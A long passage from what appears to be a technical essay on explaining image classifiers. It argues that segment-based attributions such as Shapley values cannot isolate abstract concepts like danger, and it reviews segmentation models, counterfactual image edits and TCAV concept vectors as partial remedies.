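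Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a kitchen "dangerous". In the photograph, a small child is reaching for a knife on the worktop, and a segmentation model has outlined the child, the knife, the worktop and the wall. A user might want to know which regions led to the prediction (the region question), or whether the prediction rested on the concept of danger (the concept question).

We can answer the region question with Shapley values, subject to the problems with outlines and fill colours described earlier. The knife might get 0.6, the child 0.2 and the wall 0. These values don't answer the concept question, because a classifier could produce the same ones if its training photographs of danger happened to contain many knives and children.

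Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish what a model predicts from how it does so, including the cues it relies on. They warn that data with only inputs and correct labels may not be enough to recover those cues. In their car classifier example, the body of the car is a reliable cue and the highway behind it is a spurious one. An outline can separate them because they are in different places. In the kitchen example, both cues are in the knife, which contributes to the danger but also often appears in pictures labelled "dangerous".

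Answering the concept question requires a definition of "resting on danger". A workable one is that the score changes with the danger when the danger and the objects vary separately. The score should fall if the knife is in a locked glass cabinet and stay high if a pan of boiling water replaces the knife. It should also respond to dangers that look nothing like those in a kitchen, such as a frayed cable or a crumbling cliff edge.

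Segment attributions can help to plan these tests by directing attention to the knife rather than the wall. They can also rule out a concept. If nearly all of the attribution falls on a watermark in the corner, the prediction did not rest on danger, and no further test is needed. A high attribution for the knife is much weaker evidence that the prediction did rest on danger, because it fits both a classifier that recognises danger and one that recognises knives.

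### The argument premise by premise

The case against using region scores to answer the concept question has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Methods that hide and score segments assign each attribution to a region.
2. Hiding a region removes every property that the region carries.
3. An abstract concept may share its region with other properties, span several regions or have no region.
4. Therefore, a region's score cannot isolate the concept's contribution.

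The claim that attributions belong to regions is true by construction for LIME, Shapley values and EAC. ACE and ConEx instead use segments as examples for building a concept vector, so the argument does not apply to them directly, although a vector built from pictures of knives may have a similar problem.

The claim about hiding is not quite accurate, because hiding a cup also removes its position relative to the plate and changes the number of objects on the table. Hiding the cup can also leave its shape visible, since a flat grey patch may keep the cup's outline. Both errors make it even less certain which mixture of properties the score reflects.

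People can also alter a segment instead of hiding it. LIMEcraft, for example, can recolour a skin lesion without changing its shape, which tests one property at a time. This works well for colours and stripes but less well for danger, because nobody can make a knife harmless without also changing its position, sharpness or surroundings.

Abstract concepts share their regions with other concepts, but so do concrete ones. A dog's segment contains fur, brown patches, four legs and an animal, so its attribution can't separate "dog" from "fur", just as a knife's attribution can't separate "danger" from "knife". If sharing a region ruled out explanations in terms of abstract concepts, it would also rule out explanations in terms of dogs and wheels.

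If the dog's segment has a high attribution, concluding that "the dog mattered" goes only slightly beyond the evidence, because "the dog" refers to everything in the segment. Saying that "danger" mattered because the knife's segment scored high goes further beyond it, since danger is only one property of the knife and is probably harder for a classifier to learn than the shape of a blade.

Absence is the clearest case of a concept with no region. Suppose a classifier gives "empty street" a score of 1 if it finds a street and no people, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph of an empty street, the street's segment has a Shapley value of 1 and everything else has 0. A classifier that recognises streets and ignores people produces the same values. If a third classifier checks only for the absence of people, it also gives a fully grey picture a score of 1, so its attributions add up to 1 − 1 = 0.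 Every segment gets 0, although the classifier gives the photograph a score of 1.

However, a user can discover that the first classifier takes pedestrians into account by examining pictures that contain them. If the street contains one pedestrian, the classifier outputs 0 for the complete picture and 1 for the picture without the pedestrian. The pedestrian's Shapley value is then −0.5 and the street's is 0.5.

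Some abstract concepts that seem to lack a region can be outlined. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) provides masks for phrases such as "objects likely to tip over". But a mask of a vase that is likely to tip over is also a mask of a vase, and hiding it removes both the vase and the risk. A concept that can be outlined may therefore still share its region with another concept.

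The conclusion therefore holds for hiding segments in a single picture. LIME's coefficients, Shapley values and insertion and deletion scores are all calculated from *v*(S), the class score with only the segments in S visible. If two classifiers have the same *v*(S) for every S, no calculation based on those scores can distinguish them. There may be thousands of altered copies, but they all show the same kitchen with pieces missing, and none shows the knife locked away.

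Comparing pictures weakens the conclusion. If the knife has an attribution of 0.6 in the kitchen and 0 in a shop window, the classifier must be responding to something besides the knife. Most of this evidence comes from the choice of pictures, and the class scores alone would probably show much of the difference without any segments.

### Two people in a picture

If an abstract concept spans several regions, its score must belong to more than one of them. Suppose a picture shows two people, A and B. An additive classifier adds 0.5 to the score for each visible person. A pair classifier gives 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise.

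| | Additive classifier | Pair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(none) | 0 | 0 |
| *v*(A) | 0.5 | 0 |
| *v*(B) | 0.5 | 0 |
| *v*(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 |

The interaction measures how much one person's contribution depends on the other person being visible:

$$I=\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(B)\bigr]-\bigl[v(A)-v(\text{none})\bigr]=v(\text{both})-v(A)-v(B)+v(\text{none})$$

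For the additive classifier, showing A adds 0.5 whether or not B is visible, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the pair classifier, showing A adds 1 if B is visible and nothing if B is hidden, so the interaction is 1. A negative interaction means the evidence overlaps, as in the earlier example, where scores of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for both give an interaction of −0.2.

The Shapley values miss the difference because they divide the interaction equally between the two people:

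$$\phi_A=\bigl[v(A)-v(\text{none})\bigr]+\frac{I}{2}$$

In the additive classifier, the region gets 0.5 credit on its own and 0 from the interaction. In the pair classifier, it gets 0 on its own and 0.5 from the interaction. Reporting the interaction separately distinguishes these two sources of credit, so it is an improvement over region scores alone.

Measuring interactions takes more computation as the number of segments grows, since twenty segments form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The interaction within a pair can also depend on what else is visible. For the earlier "trio" classifier, which needs all three people, any two of them have an interaction of 0 when the third is hidden and 1 when the third is visible, so measuring pairs with the rest of the picture hidden would show no interaction.

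Even a correctly measured interaction does not identify the concept. Suppose A and B are facing each other. One classifier gives a score of 1 to pictures with exactly two people, and another gives 1 to pictures in which two people face each other.

| Picture | Exactly two people | Two people facing each other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B facing each other | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 |
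| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A and B back to back | 1 | 0 |
| A third person added, A and B still facing each other | 0 | 1 |

The interaction is 1 for both classifiers because its formula uses only the first four pictures, on which they agree. Hiding people cannot produce the last two pictures. Any other formula that uses only the scores for the first four pictures would also give both classifiers the same value.

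Segments can still help make the missing pictures. If A stands on the left looking right, and B stands on the right looking left, an experimenter can cut both people out and swap their positions. They then stand back to back, with the same faces, clothes and sizes. The classifier that counts people still scores 1, but the one that requires them to face each other drops to 0. The edit may leave seams or gaps in the background, so the experimenter should also move the people while keeping them facing each other and check that the score holds.

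A classifier could keep its score when the people are swapped without counting them, for example by giving 1 whenever people fill at least a third of the picture. Adding a third person distinguishes this classifier from one that checks for exactly two people, because the area filled by people grows while their number is no longer two. Each new picture rules out only some alternatives, and the experimenter has to think of an alternative before testing it.

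Ghorbani and colleagues applied a similar idea to a real classifier when they tested ACE with collages that kept the segments but not their arrangement. Zebra skin, king snake patterns and basketball jerseys still seemed to be enough for the classifier to name the class, so the arrangement of the parts can't have been essential for those classes. Hiding the parts one at a time would not have shown this.

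### Classifiers trained on abstract labels

The examples so far use invented classifiers with simple rules. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti report that real classifiers trained on abstract labels often do poorly. They examined eight publications in detail. These cover six lines of work, five of which have a macro F1 score.

F1 combines precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of pictures that should have the label that receive it. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures "danger", is right about 20 of them, and misses another 60 pictures that show danger. Its precision is 20/100 = 0.20, its recall is 20/80 = 0.25, and its F1 is 2 × 0.20 × 0.25 / (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.22. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

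| Year | Pictures | Examples of labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Social media | love, travel, beauty | 0.18 |
| 2017 | Advertisements | danger, fun, beauty | 0.16 |
| 2021 | Political news | abortion, justice, democrat | 0.25 |
| 2021 | Social media | harmony, power, beauty | 0.23 |
| 2022 | Advertisements | danger, fun, beauty | 0.15 |

The political classifier had the most help in training, with a million pictures and the text of the accompanying news articles. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti take its small lead as a sign that more data alone will not solve the problem. However, the figure of 0.25 is rough. They calculated it themselves from scores for individual words. They excluded the names of politicians and news outlets, but the remaining words include "Thursday", "meeting" and "white", so the figure is not purely a score for abstract concepts.

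They also argue that purely statistical classifiers may be insufficient, because three of the six approaches add explicit knowledge or reasoning. The reported scores don't support this. The two systems with added knowledge or reasoning that have reported scores got 0.23 and 0.15, while the three statistical ones got 0.18, 0.16 and 0.25. The systems also used different pictures and labels, which makes their scores hard to compare.

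These results are more relevant to the concept question than to segmentation. A classifier that is so often wrong about danger probably does not track danger closely, whichever regions it uses. But the low scores do not show that the lack of an outline causes the errors. People disagree about such labels and many labels have few examples, which could also lower the scores. A classifier choosing among hundreds of labels can also score 0.16 and still be far better than chance. The systems date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current vision-language models can recognise. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a survey, covers abstract concepts in video, where movement can provide evidence that a single frame lacks.

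The advertisement collection is unusual in having regions for abstract concepts. It contains 13,938 pictures with symbolic labels, a list of 221 symbols, and boxes that mark where the symbols are. A researcher could compare these boxes with a classifier's segment attributions for "danger". This would test plausibility, because the boxes show what people took to be the symbol, not what the classifier used. Advertisements are also an easy case, since a designer has often chosen one object to represent the idea. A street scene with a cyclist in a lorry driver's blind spot may show danger without containing any such symbol.

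Martinez Pandiani and Presutti suggest that objects and facial expressions may be crucial for recognising abstract concepts. If so, segments should be fairly good for identifying which regions these classifiers rely on, because segmentation models outline objects and faces well. Whether a classifier that combines knives, flames and frightened faces has a concept of danger would still depend on how it handles images of danger that contain none of these.

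The usual test pictures offer little evidence of whether these methods can explain abstract concepts. ImageNet, on which researchers tested EAC, ConEx and many of the other methods, has few or no abstract classes. Open Images, a collection of nine million pictures, includes "peace", "pollution" and "violence" but marks them as unsuitable for training. Words in COCO's captions are also more concrete on average than those in ArtEmis, a collection of people's emotional responses to paintings, scoring 3.55 compared with 2.81 on the concreteness ratings. High insertion scores on ImageNet and COCO therefore do not show that a method can explain a prediction of "danger".

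### Heat maps for words

An image generator allows a more direct comparison of different kinds of word, because each word of its prompt can have its own heat map. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, made such maps for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise in repeated steps. At each step, the network assigns weights to the words of the prompt at each position in the picture. These cross-attention weights control how much information from each word reaches that position. DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps, enlarges the weights for one word to the size of the picture and adds them up:

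$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t,\,i,\,h}\tilde F^{(i,h)}_{t,k}(x,y)$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged weight for word *k* at position (*x*, *y*). The sum runs over the steps *t*, the layers *i* and the attention heads *h*, which are parallel sets of weights within a layer. DAAM turns the heat map into a mask by keeping the positions whose total is at least a chosen fraction of the map's maximum.

DAAM doesn't need a segmentation model and doesn't hide any part of the image. It produces a map for every word, and even for a comma, because the weights at each position have to add up to 1 across the prompt. So having a map isn't evidence that a word refers to a region.

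Tang and colleagues compared the masks for nouns with outlines that annotators had drawn on 200 generated pictures. On the half with realistic prompts, the average overlap (IoU) for all countable nouns was 60.7% at the best setting, compared with 21.1% for a mask covering the whole picture. So the maps for nouns fall largely in the right places.

They could not test verbs this way because it was unclear what an annotator should outline. For "people running", it could be only the knees and feet, or also the swinging arms. Instead, they showed people finished heat maps and asked how well the highlighting reflected the word, from "bad" to "excellent". They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, with three raters for each word.

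Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good" or slightly better on average, while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". In one example, the map for a numeral highlighted the edges of the giraffes, and the map for an adverb highlighted the runner's feet and the blurred ground. The giraffes' edges are a reasonable place to look when counting, but they are not the number itself, which fits the claim that a number has no region of its own. Even so, more than 80% of the ratings for numerals and adverbs were between "fair" and "excellent".

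The averages leave out the hardest words because Tang and colleagues removed any word that even one of the three raters marked as too abstract to interpret. Only six of the 14 parts of speech had enough ratings left. Raters often could not interpret prepositions, so the study has no average for words such as "on", even though people can easily see in a picture that one thing is on another.

Tang and colleagues accept that several maps could suit the same word, and say they aim to show that the maps are plausible, not to compare their quality. A rater who approves of a map for "running" has not checked whether changing that word would change those pixels.

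Their overlap measurements somewhat support the claim that abstract concepts share regions. When a noun is the object of a verb, on average 75.6% of the noun's mask lies inside the verb's mask, while only 46.3% of the verb's mask lies inside the noun's. This suggests that the mask for an action tends to cover the thing acted on and a good deal of the area around it. The comparison needs some caution because even unrelated words overlap heavily, with about 65% of each mask inside the other.

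Adjectives show why a rater's approval can be misleading. Tang and colleagues generated pictures of a rusty shovel in a clean shed, then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while keeping the layout fixed. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey or wooden. The map for "rusty" also extended well beyond the shovel. A rater might reasonably mark it down for that, but the map seems to reflect how the adjective affects the whole picture. Replacing the word gives better evidence of faithfulness than the ratings do, although it was tried on only a few prompts.

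Comparing two words' maps can reveal something that neither map shows alone. For prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the animals. When the two nouns' masks overlapped little, 72% to 78% of the pictures contained both things, compared with 10% to 36% when they overlapped heavily. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) develops this comparison by tracking how pairs of words compete for space at each step, which DAAM hides by summing over the steps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead uses the attention heads most relevant to a concept, since different heads respond to different kinds of concept. A numeral's map may therefore be poor partly because DAAM combines all the heads.

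DAAM's results do not transfer directly to segment attribution, because they concern a generator, which produces pixels from words, rather than a classifier, which produces a score from pixels. They support the premise that numbers and ways of acting are harder to place in a picture than objects are, but they don't test whether segment scores can isolate such concepts. A more direct test would be to train one classifier to respond to the number of people and another to their arrangement, confirm that the classifiers differ in this way on pictures that vary number and arrangement separately, and then ask participants to tell which classifier is which from the segment attributions.

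## Whether newer segmentation models solve the problem

The best argument for segment methods is that their vocabulary is limited only by the segmentation model they use. If a model could find a region for any description, a user could type "watermark", "snow" or "things a child could reach", and the explanation would score whatever the model outlined. The method would not need a fixed list of words, or a filter like ConEx's that disfavors the background. Segmentation models have come much closer to this since late 2025. But the argument holds only if they find the right regions and a region's score is informative about the concept in the description.

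### What SAM 3 accepts

SAM and SAM 2 outline whatever lies at a point or inside a box. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, can also work from a short noun phrase, examples, or both. The user gives an example by drawing a box around an object and marking it as a match or a mistake. Given a box around one dog, SAM 3 looks for all the dogs in the picture. This could be useful for explanations, because people can often point to a suspicious pattern, such as a printed code on a document, before they know what to call it.

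The vocabulary is much larger than those of the earlier methods. ConEx had a few thousand concepts, while SAM 3's main training set has 4 million distinct phrases and 52 million masks. Its benchmark covers 207,000 phrases. On the part of the benchmark that three people annotated independently, *SAM 3* reports a score of 54.1, which is 74% of the estimated human score of 72.8. The score combines two abilities:

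$$\text{cgF}_1 = 100\times \text{pmF}_1\times \text{MCC}$$

The first factor, pmF₁, measures how well the masks match when the phrase applies to something in the picture. The second, a correlation between −1 and 1, measures how well the model decides whether the phrase applies at all. SAM 3 gets about 0.66 for its masks and 0.82 for its decisions, and 100 × 0.66 × 0.82 is about 54.

SAM 3 computes one score for whether a concept is present anywhere in the picture, separately from outlining it, and multiplies each candidate mask's own score by this presence score. A low presence score for "person" therefore indicates that no person is present, which earlier segmentation models did not report. The number of masks also gives a count, and SAM 3 counted correctly in 93.8% of the pictures in CountBench, a counting test. So a tool built on SAM 3 could report that a street is empty or that a photograph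 contains three people. It still couldn't hide the emptiness or the number to see how a classifier's output changes, because neither is a region of the picture.

The four million phrases also do not cover every kind of concept in proportion. *SAM 3* gives "cozy" as an example of a subjective description and "brand identity" as an example of a phrase that may have no region at all. During data collection, annotators could reject phrases that were ambiguous or impossible to tie to a region. This is sensible for training a segmentation model, but it means the vocabulary probably grew mostly by adding things that can be outlined.

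SAM 3 also has trouble with specialised names from outside its training data, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of picture such as thermal images. On RF100-VL, a group of specialised image collections, its average precision at drawing boxes was 15.2 out of 100 without further training and 36.5 after training on ten examples. A radiologist who wanted to explain a classifier of scans would therefore probably have to train SAM 3 first. SAM 3 also has difficulty with longer descriptions, because it handles only one or two attributes at a time. Meta's researchers get around this by pairing it with a language model, which breaks a request into simple phrases, inspects the masks and tries again until they look right.

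### Regions for uses and hazards

SAM 3 was not designed for a request such as "where can I safely store the knife?" In February 2026, Sahoo and Gkioxari published a benchmark and a model, ConverSeg-Net, for such requests, a task they call conversational segmentation. They divide the concepts involved into five families. The table gives an example of each family and the percentage overlap between the predicted and correct masks, averaged over pictures. LISA is an earlier model that combines a language model with a segmentation model. The last two columns are for ConverSeg-Net before and after they trained it on conversational requests.

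| Family | Example | SAM 3 | LISA | ConverSeg-Net before | ConverSeg-Net after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | weathered wooden furniture | 47.5 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| Space and layout | items blocking the walkway | 40.2 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 70.9 |
| Relations and events | the player about to catch the ball | 44.1 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Affordances and functions | surfaces suitable for hot cookware | 35.7 | 50.1 | 52.3 | 68.7 |
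| Physics and safety | sharp objects posing a hazard | 25.9 | 46.6 | 41.8 | 64.2 |

An affordance is something an object allows a person to do, such as sit on it. Before the extra training, all the models in the table scored lower on affordances and on physics and safety than on entities. The training helped most with physics and safety, raising the score by 22.4 points and narrowing the gap with entities from 24.2 points to 9.8. This suggests that hazards can be outlined, and that models did it poorly largely because they had been trained on few examples.

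Almost all of the examples came from other models, because drawing masks and inventing requests by hand would have been too expensive.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, describes five to seven regions of a photograph.
2. A detector draws a box for each description, and SAM 2 turns the box into a mask.
3. Gemini checks that the mask matches the description and chooses between the original mask and a refined one.
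4. Gemini writes requests from the five families and picks the regions that satisfy each one.
5. Gemini checks each request against its mask.

This process produced 106,000 training pairs without human checking. Sahoo and Gkioxari added an equal number of requests that match nothing in the picture, such as one for a wine glass when the table has none, so the model would learn to return an empty mask.

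Human annotators checked the 1,687 pairs in the benchmark. They agreed with Gemini on about 70% of the candidates, even though they could see its answer first. Some of the disagreements were about incomplete masks or repeated objects rather than the meaning of the request, so the disagreement rate of about 30% overstates how often Gemini got a concept wrong. But no one removed the remaining errors from the training data.

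The same process generated the requests for training and testing, which gives ConverSeg-Net an advantage. The advantage may not be large, because Seg-Zero, a larger model not trained on this data, scored 60.9 on physics and safety and 69.2 overall, compared with 64.2 and 70.8 for ConverSeg-Net. The order of difficulty is also less certain than it appears in the table. On a smaller set of 493 pairs with masks based on human annotations, SAM 3 scored lowest on space and layout, at 27.0, compared with 36.6 on physics and safety.

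These models can therefore outline many things that a person would call hazards. But ConverSeg-Net learned mostly Gemini's judgement of which objects are hazardous, so an explanation that used its masks would depend on that judgement as well as on the outlines.

### Appearance, context and reasoning

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSeg-R1*, sort concepts by what a model must consider to find them. A model can find a vehicle by appearance alone. An animal is camouflaged only in relation to its background, so finding a camouflaged animal requires context. Some requests also require reasoning. For example, their model outlines a water bottle when the problem is dehydration and a birdhouse when the problem is birds caught in the rain.

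The model, also called ConceptSeg-R1, combines SAM 3 with a vision-language model. It receives a new picture and several reference pictures, all but one of which have boxes marking the target. The language model proposes a rule that fits the boxes, uses it to find the missing box, then applies it to the new picture. It passes its result to SAM 3 partly as a short phrase and partly as numbers from its hidden layers, which can carry more detail than a phrase. If SAM 3 is confident about a short request, the system skips these steps and uses SAM 3's mask.

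During training, part of the reward is the overlap for the missing box multiplied by the overlap for the new picture. If the model gets an overlap of 0.9 on the new picture but only 0.1 on the missing box, this part is 0.09. A lucky guess or a rule that works for only one picture therefore adds little to the reward.

| Level | Test | ConceptSeg-R1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Everyday objects and species | 92.1 | 91.8 (SAM 3) |
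| Context | Camouflaged animals and objects | 88.3 | 61.4 (SAM 3) |
| Reasoning | Logical requests | 76.7 | 53.3 (SAM 3 with a language model) |

These scores are mean IoU in per cent. On the logical requests, Seg-Zero has a mean IoU of 49.3 but scores only 9.8 on a weighted F-measure, which combines precision and recall for the target's pixels. This is probably because mean IoU also counts background that a model correctly leaves out. If so, a score near 50 means almost complete failure. ConceptSeg-R1 still leads on the F-measure for logical requests, with 60.2 against 29.3 for SAM 3 with a language model, but the task is further from solved than the mean IoU of 76.7 suggests.

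The camouflage result also overstates ConceptSeg-R1's general ability, because Zhao and colleagues trained the model on 4,040 pictures from the collection that supplied the test pictures. Its result on a separate set of logical requests is better evidence, because they did not train it on that set. But that test has only 89 pictures, and SAM 3 generated the test's reference masks from boxes before people removed the bad ones.

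### Whether the models follow the meaning of a phrase

A model can outline the right object without understanding the phrase it was given. If the only bird in a picture is a dove, a model that ignores the word "living" will give the same mask for "living dove" as one that understands it. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with CAFE, a collection of 2,146 edited pictures. Each edit changes what the target is or seems to be, but keeps its outline. The model receives a phrase that fits the edited picture and a misleading one.

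| What the edit changes | Example | Correct phrase | Misleading phrase | Misleading phrases that SAM 3 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | A suitcase painted like a giraffe | suitcase | giraffe | 10.3% |
| Surroundings | A teddy bear in the snow | teddy bear | polar bear | 7.9% |
| Material | A dove turned into crystal | amethyst crystal | living dove | 66.3% |

Overall, SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the misleading phrases. In nearly all of these cases, its mask overlapped the edited object, so someone looking only at the outline would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. For 37.8% of the pictures with a changed material, SAM 3 accepted the misleading phrase and failed to find the object when given the correct one. Grounded SAM 2, a later relative of the GroundedSAM that ConEx uses, accepted 94.5% of the misleading phrases.

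Asking GPT-5.5 to verify SAM 3's masks reduced the error rate for changed materials from 66.3% to 29.2%, and the overall error rate to 13.5%. However, the error rate for changed surroundings rose from 7.9% to 12.0%.

The 66.3% figure may make SAM 3's understanding of objects look worse than it is. Many people would call a crystal dove a dove, so an error here may simply mean that SAM 3 matched the noun but not the word "living". Missing such a word would matter a great deal for danger, though, because a rubber knife can have the same outline as a steel one, and only the difference in material makes the steel one dangerous.

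### A mask does not show why its pixels matter

Suppose a future segmentation model made none of these mistakes, and a user typed "unsafe object" for the kitchen photograph with the child and the knife. The segmentation model would outline the knife, which has a Shapley value of 0.6, and the user would conclude that danger contributed 0.6 to the score.

Another user types "shiny object" and a third types "kitchen tool". If the knife is the only shiny object and the only kitchen tool, all three users get the same mask. They also get the same value, because the phrase isn't used to calculate it. The three users would attribute the prediction to danger, shine and kitchen tools respectively, based on the same value of 0.6.

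The mask for "unsafe object" is evidence of what the segmentation model associates with the phrase, not of why the classifier uses those pixels. Hiding the knife removes its shape, shine and danger together, however good the segmentation model is. A better model may even make it more tempting to treat the mask as an explanation of the classifier, since it can return a mask for almost any theory the user types in.

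Comparing attributions across pictures can help, as with the knife in the shop window. Newer segmentation models make this much easier, because they can find the regions for "unsafe object" and "shiny object" in thousands of pictures without anyone drawing them. If the regions for "unsafe object" consistently have high attributions and the regions for "shiny object" do not, danger is the more likely explanation.

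But this comparison works only if the segmentation model recognises danger by cues the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the segmentation model marks every knife as unsafe, including rubber ones, and the classifier responds to blade shape. The regions for "unsafe object" would then have high attributions in many pictures. The user would take this as confirmation that the classifier recognises danger, when both models rely on shape. SAM 3's results for changed materials make this a realistic worry.

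### Changing the property and keeping the objects

A stronger test changes the property being tested while keeping the objects in the picture. To test for danger, an experimenter could move the knife out of the child's reach instead of hiding it. The table shows how three invented classifiers would respond. The first detects blade shapes, the second detects shiny metal, and the third detects actual danger to the child.

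| Picture | Blade shape | Shiny metal | Danger to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knife hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blade made matt but still sharp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knife moved out of the child's reach | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The picture with the hidden knife gives the same result for all three, while the last two pictures distinguish them. Researchers call such pictures counterfactual because they show how the scene would have looked if one thing had been different.

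CAFE is an example of this approach, although Liang and colleagues used it to test segmentation models, not to explain a classifier's prediction. Hiding the dove would remove its shape and feathers together, so it couldn't show which of them matters more to SAM 3. Turning the dove into crystal keeps the shape but removes the feathers, and SAM 3 often still accepts "living dove". Painting a suitcase like a giraffe adds the pattern without the shape, and SAM 3 usually rejects "giraffe". These results suggest that SAM 3 relies more on shape than on surface or material. Similar pictures could test which of these cues a bird classifier uses, but the result for SAM 3 can't be assumed to apply to it.

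The main risk is that an edit changes other things too. In CAFE, Gemini 3 wrote the instructions for each edit and an image-editing model carried them out. Only 2,146 of the 48,423 edited pictures, or 4.4%, passed the checks. People removed pictures that had visible faults, targets that no longer matched their masks, or implausible instructions. At least two of three reviewers then had to approve each remaining picture. Not every rejected picture had an unwanted change, but the low pass rate shows that such a test requires a lot of checking.

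Even an approved edit can change several properties at once. A crystal dove differs from a living one in colour, texture and transparency as well as in being alive, so any of these could explain a fall in a classifier's "bird" score. The problem is likely to be worse for danger. An editing model told to make a kitchen safe may tidy the worktop, brighten the room or make the child smile, because safe kitchens in its training pictures looked like that. The explanation would then depend on the editing model's associations instead of the segmentation model's. Reviewers can catch a new smile, but they may not notice faint traces of editing that affect a classifier.

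A control edit, like the one suggested for the two people facing each other, can reduce this problem. Suppose the classifier gives the original kitchen a score of 0.9 for "dangerous", and the score falls to 0.4 when the editing model moves the knife out of reach. The experimenter also has the model move the knife by the same distance along the worktop, where the child can still reach it, and the score falls to 0.8. Moving the knife and leaving traces of editing would therefore account for about 0.1 of the drop. The estimated effect of putting the knife out of reach is

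$$s(\text{moved, within reach})-s(\text{moved, out of reach})=0.8-0.4=0.4$$

This subtraction is fair only if the two edits have similar side effects. If the high shelf is also darker than the worktop, some of the 0.4 may come from the lighting. So the experimenter should repeat the comparison with other kitchens and other ways of removing the danger, such as replacing the child with an adult cook.

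Segmentation models can help with this test by masking the knife and the child. The masks can confine the edit to those objects, and comparing the pixels outside the masks before and after the edit can reveal unwanted changes. This comparison cannot reveal unwanted changes inside the masks, such as a knife that became shorter or duller when the editing model moved it.

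## Testing a named concept in a hidden layer

Editing a photograph to remove a danger risks changing something else. Someone with access to the explained model's hidden layers can change the activations instead of the picture, but first has to know which change corresponds to "danger". They can learn this from example pictures, some that show the concept and some that don't. ConEx built its concept vectors from masked regions, but whole pictures also work and don't require anyone to decide where in the picture the danger is.

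### From examples to a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the best-known method of this kind. ACE uses TCAV to rank its clusters. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user takes these steps.

1. Collect pictures of striped things of any kind, and a set of random pictures for contrast.
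2. Run both sets through the explained model and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It finds a flat boundary with most of the striped pictures on one side.
4. Take the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept vector.
5. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether the "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

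The model being explained needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did. This agreed with an earlier finding that an image of a dumbbell generated from a network included an arm holding it.

A yes-or-no label for each picture is also enough for concepts that nobody could draw an outline around. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of such methods, lists whole-picture properties such as rain and contrast alongside objects and their parts. But a concept learned only from whole-picture labels is hard to locate in a new picture.

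### The TCAV score

The last step uses the gradient of the class score, a list of how fast the score changes as each activation increases. Suppose that the layer has only two activations. For one picture of a zebra the gradient is (0.6, −0.2), and the concept vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the derivative of the score in the direction of the concept:

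$$S = 0.6\times 0.8 + (-0.2)\times 0.6 = 0.48-0.12 = 0.36$$

A move towards "striped" increases both activations. The first increase raises the "zebra" score, and the second lowers it by less. A step of length 0.1 would therefore raise the score by about 0.036. This is the raw class score, before the model converts it to a probability.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the derivative is positive:

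$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\bigl|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}$$

Here *X*<sub>k</sub> is the set of pictures of class *k*. If the derivative is positive for three of four zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign counts, so a derivative of 0.001 contributes as much as one of 0.36.

Any two sets of pictures differ in some direction, even if both are random, so a meaningless vector can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the vector many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a direction unrelated to the class. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares each score with the scores of vectors built from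 random pictures, which allows for layers where such vectors don't average exactly 0.5.

Passing either test is evidence that the direction has a stable relation to the class score, but not that it represents the concept the user named. A vector that represents knives could pass just as easily if the user labeled it "danger".

### Why sensitivity is not proof of use

The derivative describes the effect of a small hypothetical step from the picture's actual activations. If a classifier recognises a muddy zebra by its mane alone, the derivative for stripes can still be positive, because visible stripes would have raised the score further. Conversely, if the score stops rising once a picture has plenty of stripes, the derivative for a clean zebra is zero, even though the score would fall sharply without them.

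Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against known behaviour by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. To see which networks relied on the captions, they measured accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores for the object and the caption closely followed these results.

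They also showed 50 people heat maps from two ordinary attribution methods for two of the networks. The participants correctly judged whether the object or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This supports the claim that showing where a network responds does not explain what it responds to. But nobody asked the participants to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment compares a calculated number with people's reading of a heat map.

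### Concept maps and attributions

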